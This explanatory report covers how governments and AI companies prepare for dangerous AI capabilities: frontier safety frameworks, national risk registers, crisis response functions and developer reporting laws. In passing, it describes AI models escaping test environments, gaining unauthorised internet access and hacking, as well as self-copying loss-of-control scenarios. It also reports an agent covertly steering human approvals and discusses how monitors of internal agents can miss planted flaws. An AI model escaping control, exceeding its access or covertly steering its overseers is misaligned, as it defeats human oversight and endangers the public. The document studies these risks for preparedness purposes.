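# How Governments Prepare for Dangerous Capabilities in Advanced AI

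## What government preparedness means and why states took it up

Government preparedness for advanced AI is the work a state does in advance to notice when AI models become able to contribute to severe, large-scale harm, and to act when they do. The models at issue are the most capable general-purpose systems, built by a small number of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A preparedness framework is a standing process that sets out what to watch for, how to test for it, who decides and what follows. Companies wrote the first frameworks in 2023, for their own models, and governments at first only encouraged them. The European Union and California later made such frameworks part of their rules for large developers, and in 2026 the United States government began to set a threshold of its own.

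### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could contribute to severe, large-scale harm. An early and influential list comes from Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, who had in mind harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Their list has nine entries, including deception and political strategy. Most current work concerns four kinds, and a plain example of each would be:

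- Cyber attack: a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software and writes the code that exploits it.
- Biological weapons: a model coaches a person with only basic training through making a dangerous pathogen, correcting mistakes along the way.
- Loss of control: a model breaks out of the computer environment its developer put it in, copies itself to outside servers and keeps running there.
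- Automated AI research: a model does the work of expert AI researchers, so that more dangerous models arrive sooner than anyone planned for.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places cyber attacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. The distinction matters because training a model to refuse criminals does nothing to prevent harm the model causes without a criminal's involvement. Automated AI research differs from these dangers because it injures nobody directly, but it shortens the time available to prepare for all of them.

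A dangerous capability causes harm only if somebody misuses the model or the model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Shevlane and colleagues proposed assuming that one of these will happen, and treating the model as highly dangerous if its abilities would then be enough to cause extreme harm. This lets evaluators try to test what the model can do instead of guessing at human intentions, which nobody can test in advance. They also need to compare the model with the tools people already have. Specialists use the word "uplift" for how much a model raises a person's chance of causing harm beyond that baseline.

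### How company frameworks work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of published company safety policies in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, later explained the reasoning in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The policies differ a good deal in wording, but most use much the same mechanism.

A company first sets a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which it must take a specified action. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, is reached when a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The company then tests its models for signs that they are near the threshold. These tests mean little unless testers make a serious effort to bring out the most a model can do, a process called elicitation.

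If a model reaches the threshold, the company must put two kinds of safeguards in place. The first stops users from getting dangerous help. The second protects the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that in effect are the model, because anyone who obtains them can remove its trained refusals. OpenAI promises to have these safeguards in place before release for models at its "High" level, and during development for models at the level above, "Critical". A company whose safeguards are not ready holds back the release or stops developing the model.

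METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements appear in each of the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025.

| Element | Policies containing it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
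| Full elicitation in tests | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 |

Every company promises safeguards, accountability and updates, but some omit the commitments that would bind them. In METR's count, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds, and five companies do not commit to fully eliciting their models' capabilities. Only six policies contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

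A count like this shows that a passage exists but doesn't measure its quality. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They acknowledge that this is a harsh standard for a young field. Even so, a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

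### What only a state can do

Anthropic's policy has since become the main example of competition weakening a promise to halt. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested no single company could slow down without regulators. METR's count includes Anthropic's older text, so its figures for halting predate the change.

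Outsiders with no product to sell had expected the same thing, so this may be more than a company excusing itself. In *Scaling AI Safely*, a response to a US government consultation, the Federation of American Scientists supported company frameworks but held that they could not replace public policy. It compared AI developers to firms that emit greenhouse gases, because each accounts for its own conduct while nobody accounts for the total. It also worried that companies that looked careful would make regulation seem less urgent.

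Governments can compel AI companies to share information that they might not volunteer. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) that voluntary sharing between AI companies and the US government would probably be insufficient as the companies had more to lose from openness. California already requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would legally count as a violation.

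To judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon, an evaluator also has to know which steps are hard and which adversaries are stuck on them. Much of this knowledge is classified and held by states. CNAS adds that companies lack both the expertise and the commercial incentive to manage national security risks.

Governments can also set rules for the whole industry. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, observe that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that there is no reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one. They want states to harmonise, verify and enforce developers' commitments. A common rule would answer the complaint about competitors pushing ahead, but only for competitors under the same government, not for rivals abroad.

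The strongest case for government preparedness comes from emergencies. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud computers. Someone has to detect it, an agency has to take responsibility for the problem, and someone needs the legal power to make the cloud provider shut the machines down. Each of these is a response function, something a government must be able to do in a crisis. The developer can help with detection, but it has no authority over another company's data centre.

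Governments may not yet do this work well. The think tank CNAS says that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the US government is trying to catch up. It recommends that the government build three capacities.

Situational awareness is the ability to track what new models can do and understand what that means for national security. CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US body that tests advanced models, to lead this work with adequate funding. CNAS also wants legal protection for whistleblowers in AI companies, and a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case voluntary measures fail.

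Policy agility is the ability to change rules quickly once a risk becomes real. The recommendations for it are mostly administrative: a working group under the White House's science and national security offices, contingency plans for particular scenarios, and regular reports to Congress. Incident response, the third capacity, is the ability to contain the damage. It requires joint exercises with companies, up-to-date playbooks, and a review after each incident to improve monitoring and rules. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped an isolated test environment, gained unauthorised access to the internet and begun hacking. CNAS analysts saw this as a real case for incident response and called it the first publicly known incident of its kind.

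CNAS wrote for an administration that distrusts regulation, and it argues that preparedness can protect innovation because a disaster could set AI back as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. This argument by analogy is plausible. The three capacities are a sensible way to divide the work, but they remain a proposal, and no government has yet tested all three in a serious AI crisis.

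### Ranking risks, or fixing rules in advance

Governments have long planned for floods, epidemics and terrorism, usually by ranking risks by likelihood and impact and preparing for the highest-ranked. Mengesha and colleagues doubt that this works for AI, because expert forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. They cite the UK as a warning. Pandemic influenza topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19. The UK's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those with an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 years. A new and poorly understood AI risk can easily fall outside both limits.

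The alternative, which underlies the company frameworks, is the if-then commitment, a rule fixed in advance. If a model reaches a given capability, the developer puts a given measure in place, and delays the model if the measure is not ready. Karnofsky's 2024 primer is the standard statement of the idea, though he did not invent the term. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with others, had recommended "if-then commitments" in *Science* earlier that year.

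In Karnofsky's detailed example, the "if" is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He pictures someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined person's attempts to get such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it. Because practical tests are easier than building an actual weapon, he suggests leaving a buffer by acting once test results show that the capability is near.

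The approach is politically attractive because people who disagree about when a capability will arrive can support the same rule. Those who expect it next year would get safeguards soon if they are right, while those who think it will never arrive would pay for little more than the tests. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky also acknowledges three limits: testers can never fully rule out a hidden capability, the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of, and the method suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

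If-then rules have two more difficulties that matter especially for a state. They remove the need to forecast when a danger will arrive, but somebody still has to foresee which danger it will be, and a threshold for the wrong one would have failed as badly as the influenza plan did. Some responses also take years to build. Karnofsky himself expects companies to estimate when a capability will arrive so that they can have security ready, and a government that has to pass a law or train a response team needs even more notice. Mengesha and colleagues therefore say that if-then commitments only "partially" avoid the need for prediction, and they would test response functions against a wide range of scenarios.

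### From Seoul to a US threshold

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily agreed to publish safety frameworks. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The next day, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These would be levels of expected harm, or of its probability, that the signatories would treat as unacceptable. They named help with chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight as possible severe risks, and planned to discuss proposals at the next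 summit, in France.

That summit took place in Paris in February 2025. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes an event devoted to investment, from which the organisers had removed almost all discussion of risk. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the closing statement. The joint effort lost momentum there, and individual jurisdictions took the next steps.

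In October 2023, a US executive order set a compute threshold, which uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy for capability. It singled out models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), issued on 2 June 2026, instead directed officials to set a threshold based on cyber capability itself, through a classified process. In August, the White House said the accompanying voluntary framework was complete but would not disclose its contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and Conner (2026) could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

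A threshold for one kind of danger is only a piece of a preparedness framework. To build a whole one, a government has to:

1. choose which dangers to prepare for;
2. get information from developers, including about models they have not released;
3. test models for dangerous capabilities;
4. set the threshold at which something must happen;
5. decide who sets that threshold and who checks the decision;
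6. attach actions and legal force to it;
7. protect society before the capability spreads;
8. detect incidents and respond to them.

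## Choosing which dangers to prepare for

A national risk register is a government's ranked list of the emergencies its country might face, and departments use it to decide what to plan for. The UK's is useful to study because parliamentary and public inquiries have criticised its method in detail. The full version, the National Security Risk Assessment, is secret. The public version, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July.

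### How the register ranks threats

Every risk has an owner, usually a government department. The owner writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst version of the event that is still plausible, and scores it for likelihood and impact. Panels of experts then challenge the result. According to official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), every risk gets a worst case so that officials don't compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

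The two scores place each risk on a five-by-five grid. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the likelihood bands run from below 0.2% to above 25%, and the impact scale runs from minor to catastrophic. Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over the next five years and deliberate attacks over the next two, because malicious threats change faster. A pandemic from an unknown disease, for example, has a likelihood of 5–25% and a catastrophic impact. The 2026 edition contains 87 single risks and eight linked scenarios.

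This works tolerably for river floods, which have happened often enough to estimate their frequency. The House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) concluded that without such a record, an estimate of likelihood can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. The middle bands of the current grid each span a factor of five, so an error of that size moves a risk by one or two rows. The committee also found a bias against unlikely but very damaging events.

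### Why advanced AI fits badly

The time limit is the most obvious difficulty, although it is now less strict than Mengesha and colleagues suggest. Their two-year limit still holds for malicious risks, such as terrorists using a model to make a weapon. A five-year limit would presumably apply to a model that escaped its developer by accident. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, told the House of Lords committee that officials should also assess how fast a risk can go from unlikely to likely, which they called its velocity. This seems especially important for AI, since officials could correctly rate a danger as unlikely in one edition and find it likely by the next.

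The register's lowest published likelihood band goes up to 0.2% over five years, or roughly one in 2,500 years. Mengesha and colleagues report a likelihood floor of one in 100,000 years. Risks between those two figures therefore get the same score, even though their likelihoods can differ by a factor of forty, and anything rarer is left out. Mengesha and colleagues point out that some forecasts now place severe AI risks well above the floor. If officials accepted those forecasts, the floor would exclude nothing important, but officials have no record of past cases to check the forecasts against.

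The register's categories cause more trouble than either number. The UK Government separates acute risks, which are sudden events needing an emergency response, from chronic risks, which weaken a country gradually over years. It counts AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses chronic risks by a different method. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them. The label suits lost jobs or declining public trust, but not a sudden event such as a model copying itself to outside servers.

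Departments must explain how chronic risks make acute ones worse, so the national register does include AI as something that makes cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. This arrangement covers criminals using AI better than it covers AI acting on its own. Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, was asked whether the next national register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister replied in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the science ministry includes them in its own AI risk register. The next national register appeared five months later, and its guide still gave AI as an example of a chronic risk.

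Governments can still put AI on the grid. In Australia, 64 experts assessed five national-scale AI threats with the UK's method, according to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025). The researchers concluded that general-purpose AI poses national security risks and that existing measures against them are inadequate. Officials elsewhere could run the same kind of assessment, but their scores would rest on expert judgement, and experts on AI disagree widely.

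### The influenza plan

Before COVID-19, UK officials anticipated a pandemic but underestimated how many people a new disease could kill. In the 2017 register, they gave pandemic influenza and new infectious diseases the same likelihood score, four out of five. As the House of Lords committee recounts, the influenza scenario had up to half the population falling ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people dying. For a new disease, such as a novel coronavirus, officials expected several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. By 18 November 2021, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths from COVID-19.

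Confidence was high before the pandemic, and in 2019 an international index ranked the UK second in the world for health security. Roger Hargreaves, who directed the Cabinet Office unit in charge of the assessment, told the committee there had been "absolute consensus" that a pandemic would mean influenza. Three current and former government chief scientific advisers recommended using several scenarios for each risk. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. Officials are also reviewing the whole method, including the use of multiple scenarios, and will make changes from 2027.

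Better scenarios would not have been enough, because no method of choosing dangers helps much if nobody has to act on the results. In 2016, UK officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and an outbreak of MERS, which like COVID-19 is caused by a coronavirus, in Exercise Alice. Alice raised questions about quarantine, protective equipment and sampling in the community, all of which mattered four years later. Cygnus ended with a finding that the UK could not cope with a severe pandemic, but the House of Lords committee found that the government had still not acted on its central lessons when COVID-19 arrived.

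One witness, Kristen MacAskill, proposed a different grid to the committee. It would keep impact but replace likelihood with how well the country could respond. Recent proposals for AI start from much the same idea.

### Planning without likelihoods

Specialists use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which people cannot agree on the probabilities of different outcomes, or even on which outcomes are possible. More data will not settle the disagreement in time. Planners who accept this look for measures that would work in many different futures, instead of asking which future is most likely, and revise those measures as events unfold. Mengesha and colleagues cite earlier uses of this approach in US defence planning, financial supervision and Dutch flood protection.

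*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK Government Office for Science in June 2026, describes five AI futures for the government to plan against, without estimating how likely each one is. The scenarios are based on six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many workers it displaces, and how far countries cooperate.

| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Security |
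|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Defences contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Shared international standards limit severe misuse |
| Transformation Economy | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Systems are generally safe |
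| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI systems with concealed goals control critical systems |

The most useful comparison for preparedness is between Slow Burn and Open Frontier. Both have the lowest capability score, one out of five. But Slow Burn scores four on security and Open Frontier scores two, largely because in Open Frontier the models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best private ones. A government that watched only the most advanced developer could miss that kind of danger.

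The office's method of choosing five scenarios also has drawbacks. For the original set in 2023, it took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Five scenarios are few enough for busy officials to use, but experts tend to vote for futures they already find interesting, and a future that looked incoherent in 2023 may later seem coherent.

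The Government Office for Science left UK government action out of its scenarios so that departments could test their policies against them. Each department then has to work out what it would need. Take-Off, for example, describes AI systems that have gained control over critical infrastructure, but not who would switch them off or under what law.

### From scenarios to response functions

Mengesha and colleagues try to supply that missing step. They begin with four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyber attack. They prefer crises with a clear trigger, because the trigger marks the point when a government could step in. This preference makes them less likely to include harms that build up slowly.

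For each class, they pick three questions with two possible answers and look for a scenario to fit every combination.

| Class | Questions |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do few or many hold the AI capability? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Is that person authorised to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
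| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? Is that person authorised? Do few or many hold the capability? |
| AI and cyber | Does someone intend the outcome? Do few or many hold the capability? Does the AI act without human approval? |

In the cyber class, for example, the answers "intended", "many" and "without approval" might describe dozens of criminal gangs running AI agents that choose their own targets. If the first two answers change to "unintended" and "few", the scenario becomes one company's model attacking outside networks by mistake. OpenAI disclosed something close to this in July 2026, and officials thinking mainly about criminals could easily have overlooked it.

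Three questions give 2³ = 8 combinations of answers, so four classes should produce 32 scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues report 28 in one place and 29 in another, and the proportions in their results fit 28 but not 29 or 32. At least three of the 32 combinations therefore have no scenario. This is a minor flaw in a pilot, but it weakens the claim to cover every combination, which is the main reason for sampling this way.

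They adopted the rule because of an American mistake. In the 2000s, the US government derived a national list of emergency functions from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. If planners ranked functions by the share of scenarios that called for them, a function useful only against terrorists could score 80%, while one useful only in the other emergencies could score at most 20%, however likely those emergencies were. The old scenarios also kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed. Fixed questions do not remove this bias, since somebody still chooses the classes and the questions, but outsiders can see those choices and dispute them.

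The next step is to list what a government might have to do. Mengesha and colleagues write each response function as an action plus a target. "Contain" plus "deployment", for example, could mean making a developer switch off a model that the public is using. Their full list has 65 functions. Raters take each function through each scenario and apply three yes-or-no tests, or gates:

- Applicable (A): the scenario creates a need for the function.
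- Deployable (D): a competent government could improvise it in time, without special preparation.
- Necessary (N): the response fails without it, because there is no realistic substitute.

A function that fails the "deployable" gate stays on the list as something the government has to build in advance. Raters also score effectiveness (E) from 1 (no better than doing nothing) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis). They score side effects (X) from 1 (money and effort only) to 3 (for example, harm that lasts for years after the government stops). The scales are coarse on purpose, because a small group of raters can agree on a rough order more easily than on fine distinctions.

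A government then chooses a decision rule according to what it cares about. The "no-regret" rule favours functions that help in many futures at a tolerable cost to others. For a function c, it counts the scenarios s that meet three conditions:

No-regret(c) = |{ s : A(c,s) = 1 and E(c,s) ≥ 2 and X(c,s) ≤ 2 }|

The vertical bars mean "the number of". Here are two functions with invented ratings, which show only how the arithmetic works:

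| Invented scenario | Mobilise institutions (A, E, X) | Counts? | Contain deployment (A, E, X) | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public model starts copying itself to outside servers | 1, 2, 1 | Yes | 1, 3, 2 | Yes |
| A group has released an AI-designed pathogen | 1, 2, 1 | Yes | 0, –, – | No |
| AI agents attack hospitals that rely on the same model | 1, 2, 1 | Yes | 1, 3, 3 | No |
| Officials use AI they control to stay in power | 1, 2, 2 | Yes | 1, 1, 2 | No |
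| No-regret score | | 4 of 4 | | 1 of 4 |

Mobilising institutions scores highest by a wide margin. A government that wants only functions that can end a crisis could instead require E = 3 and keep the limit on side effects. Mobilising institutions would then score zero and containing deployment would score one. Other rules count only functions with no side effects beyond money and effort, or only those without a substitute. Once the ratings exist, changing the rule takes almost no work.

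Mengesha and colleagues describe a no-regret function as one that never backfires, but the formula only leaves scenarios where the function does severe harm out of the count. A function that helped in 27 scenarios and caused lasting damage in the 28th would still score 27. A cautious government should add a condition that X never reaches 3. The formula also leaves out price, so a treasury cannot use it to decide whether to pay for one expensive function or five cheap ones.

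### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 functions, each at most twice. They did the rating themselves, without a panel of outside experts, and they call the numbers illustrative. A full exercise would need thousands of judgements, far more than they had time to make.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. Mengesha and colleagues think that, if this holds up, a government could start work before settling how much risk it will accept. That may be true of coordination, which costs little and helps in almost any emergency, but it is less true of the functions that stop a crisis. When they counted only decisive functions, mobilising institutions fell to 4% of scenarios, and containing deployment rose to 32%, the highest score. A government that funded only what every rule recommends could end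 up well coordinated but unable to stop a crisis.

The most striking result is that some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 functions at once, while the biology scenarios needed few. A government with most of the functions might therefore still fail to contain a loss of control. I would not put much weight on the exact figure, because "necessary" is defined broadly enough to include any function that other essential measures depend on. The team may also have started with the functions it expected to matter most. Still, it is plausible that a government would need many of these functions together, since finding an escaped model is of little use without the power to shut it down.

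The scenarios also differed in how much a government could improvise. The gap between the functions each scenario required and those a competent government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyber. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that existing institutions can handle part of a biological or cyber crisis.

### What existing plans can cover

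The UK checks whether it could respond to the emergencies on its list. The Cabinet Office describes the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment as an internal review of 23 response functions, which the government calls capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated team had the job of challenging the findings. The Cabinet Office says it is acting on the weaknesses the review found, but outsiders cannot judge how serious they are because the review is internal.

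Because the register treats AI as a chronic risk, Mengesha and colleagues regard the secret assessment as the UK's only current way to prepare for a sudden AI crisis. Its use is limited because officials test the 23 functions against planning assumptions based on the common consequences of the risks in that assessment. If those risks do not include a sudden AI crisis, the test covers one only to the extent that it has the same consequences as other emergencies.

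The UK Government has a reasonable defence of planning this way. Many disasters have the same effects, so it maintains stockpiles and expert teams that are useful whatever the cause. A hospital without water needs tankers whether a pipe has burst or an AI agent has disabled the pumps. The defence is much weaker for loss of control, because responding to floods and epidemics gives a government no practice in cutting off a model's computing power.

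This suggests that governments can use existing emergency plans for much of their preparation for AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks, with changes where AI makes an attack faster or larger. New work should go first to loss of control, which existing plans cover least. Concentration of power is harder to prioritize because the government itself may be the source of the danger, and the ratings are based on the assumption that it acts in good faith.

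Governments can use the method to choose which functions to have ready, but they need thresholds to decide when to use them. In the meantime, Mengesha and colleagues recommend the inexpensive steps of naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which working contacts already exist with developers, suppliers and allied regulators. They found no UK body responsible for working out, across departments, which functions an AI crisis would require.

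## Getting information from developers

The company that built a dangerous model is the first to have the facts a government needs about it. Without those facts, officials can write emergency plans but will not know when to use them. Developers publish some of what they know, usually when they release a model. The EU, California and New York have passed laws requiring reports from developers, while the US federal government still relies mostly on what companies volunteer.

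### What officials need to know, and when

Five kinds of information matter most, each at a different time:

- Training plans, before a large training run begins, so that testers can have staff and equipment ready.
- Test results, while the model is still unreleased, and again if its abilities change.
- Internal use, throughout, because a company can put a model to work long before the public sees it.
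- Security of the model weights, before the weights are worth stealing.
- Incidents, within hours or days, while there may still be something to contain.

For a little over a year, until it was revoked, a 2023 US executive order required companies to disclose plans to train models above a compute threshold, along with the results of tests for severe risks. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the order did not require companies to run particular tests or report that a particular capability had appeared. A company could therefore test for the wrong capabilities and comply fully without giving officials any useful information.

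Hastings-Woodhouse designed reporting rules for a hypothetical AI project run by the US government, but they would suit private developers too. The project would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list, and each time "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set multiple. The choice of multiple makes a large difference. By her account, OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, OpenAI's rule would produce six rounds of tests and Google DeepMind's two.

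She would also set the threshold for reporting well below the threshold for stopping work, so that governments get the news while they still have time to act on it. For urgent news, she suggests adapting CRITIC, a system dating from 1959 that carries intelligence warnings to the US president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

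Officials also need to know which version of a model a company tested. A model tested with its safeguards on may refuse every dangerous request. Its low score then shows that the safeguards work, but not whether the model could do what was asked without them. Tests with the safeguards off show what someone who stole the model's weights could do with them, but not how safe the released product is. The position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* calls for companies to report both sets of results and finds that leading developers rarely run both kinds of test.

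### Three reporting laws

| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Reports go to | AI Office of the European Commission | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Notice of a large model | Within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations, or of knowing the model will | None | None |
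| Test results | Model report to the AI Office by release (Code of Practice) | Published summary at release | Published summary at release |
| Internal use | No separate regular report | Summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | Summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Incidents | First report in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (Code of Practice) | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
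| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Developers' duties in the EU come from the AI Act, adopted in 2024, and its Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign the Code commit to sharing a safety report on each model with the AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in July 2025, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. The table gives the dates in the Act as adopted. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act mainly concerned high-risk uses such as recruitment and did not change these dates.

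California's SB 53 was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, would originally have taken effect after ninety days, but amendments signed in March 2026 moved the date to 1 January 2027. As a result, in early December 2026 no developer yet owes New York a report. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

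Both states impose their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company at that threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The EU could fine a company with €10 billion in turnover up to €300 million. State fines can add up across violations, but a company might still prefer paying them to filing a report that it expects would drive away customers.

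Smaller differences in wording also affect what officials learn. A California provision, reproduced in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, lets developers replace the three-month cycle for internal-use summaries with another "reasonable schedule" of their own. In New York, the state's office has to agree to any such change. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York gives them 72 hours, starting when they have good reason to believe an incident has happened, which makes it harder to delay a report by investigating slowly.

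The final New York text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also has gaps. Every frontier developer must report critical incidents, but the penalty clause names only large developers. Developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights, but they must report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. The act lets the new office add reporting requirements by regulation, so the office can fix some of these gaps. That power may be the most useful part of the law, since a legislature could not easily keep a list of required facts up to date.

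### Models at work inside the company

Reports tied to a model's release arrive too late for risks that begin inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), from the AI evaluator Apollo Research, predicted that developers would use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else could. Apollo's follow-up, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" here means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request, while people supervised and approved the result.

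People read very little of what these agents do. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and staff review roughly 50 of those. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most about one in a million. Because software sorts the transcripts first, the low share doesn't prove that oversight is poor, but safety depends heavily on how well the software sorts them.

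Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report measures that would reveal this. One is a miss rate, which testers find by planting flaws, such as computer code with a hidden way in, among the agents' work:

Miss rate = planted flaws that neither software nor staff catch ÷ all planted flaws

Suppose testers plant 200 flaws, the software catches 150 and staff catch 10 of the rest. The miss rate is 40 ÷ 200, or 20%. US airport security uses a similar test, projecting fake images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. People who suspect they are being tested pay more attention, so the true miss rate would probably be higher than the measured one. Apollo has run such tests on monitoring software from Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

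A second measure is how long it takes for a person to remedy what an agent has done. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. The delay could be much longer if many flags arrived at once. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to clear, though a company would presumably reassign staff to help in an emergency.

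Companies would also list the decisions they reserve for people, such as starting a large training run, and report how often staff reject bad proposals planted among those decisions. The rejection rate matters because formal approval can be a weak check. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option their AI agent secretly favoured 86% of the time.

The quarterly summaries in California and New York could include such figures, but neither law requires them. Both require a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so officials learn only what the company chose to assess. Pistillo and colleagues want CAISSI, the US testing body previously called CAISI, to write a common standard, and outsiders to check companies' answers. Apollo does such checks and so has an interest in the proposal, but officials cannot compare companies without a standard.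 For example, Anthropic publishes how much of its research is led by AI, while OpenAI publishes how often its agents succeed at tasks.

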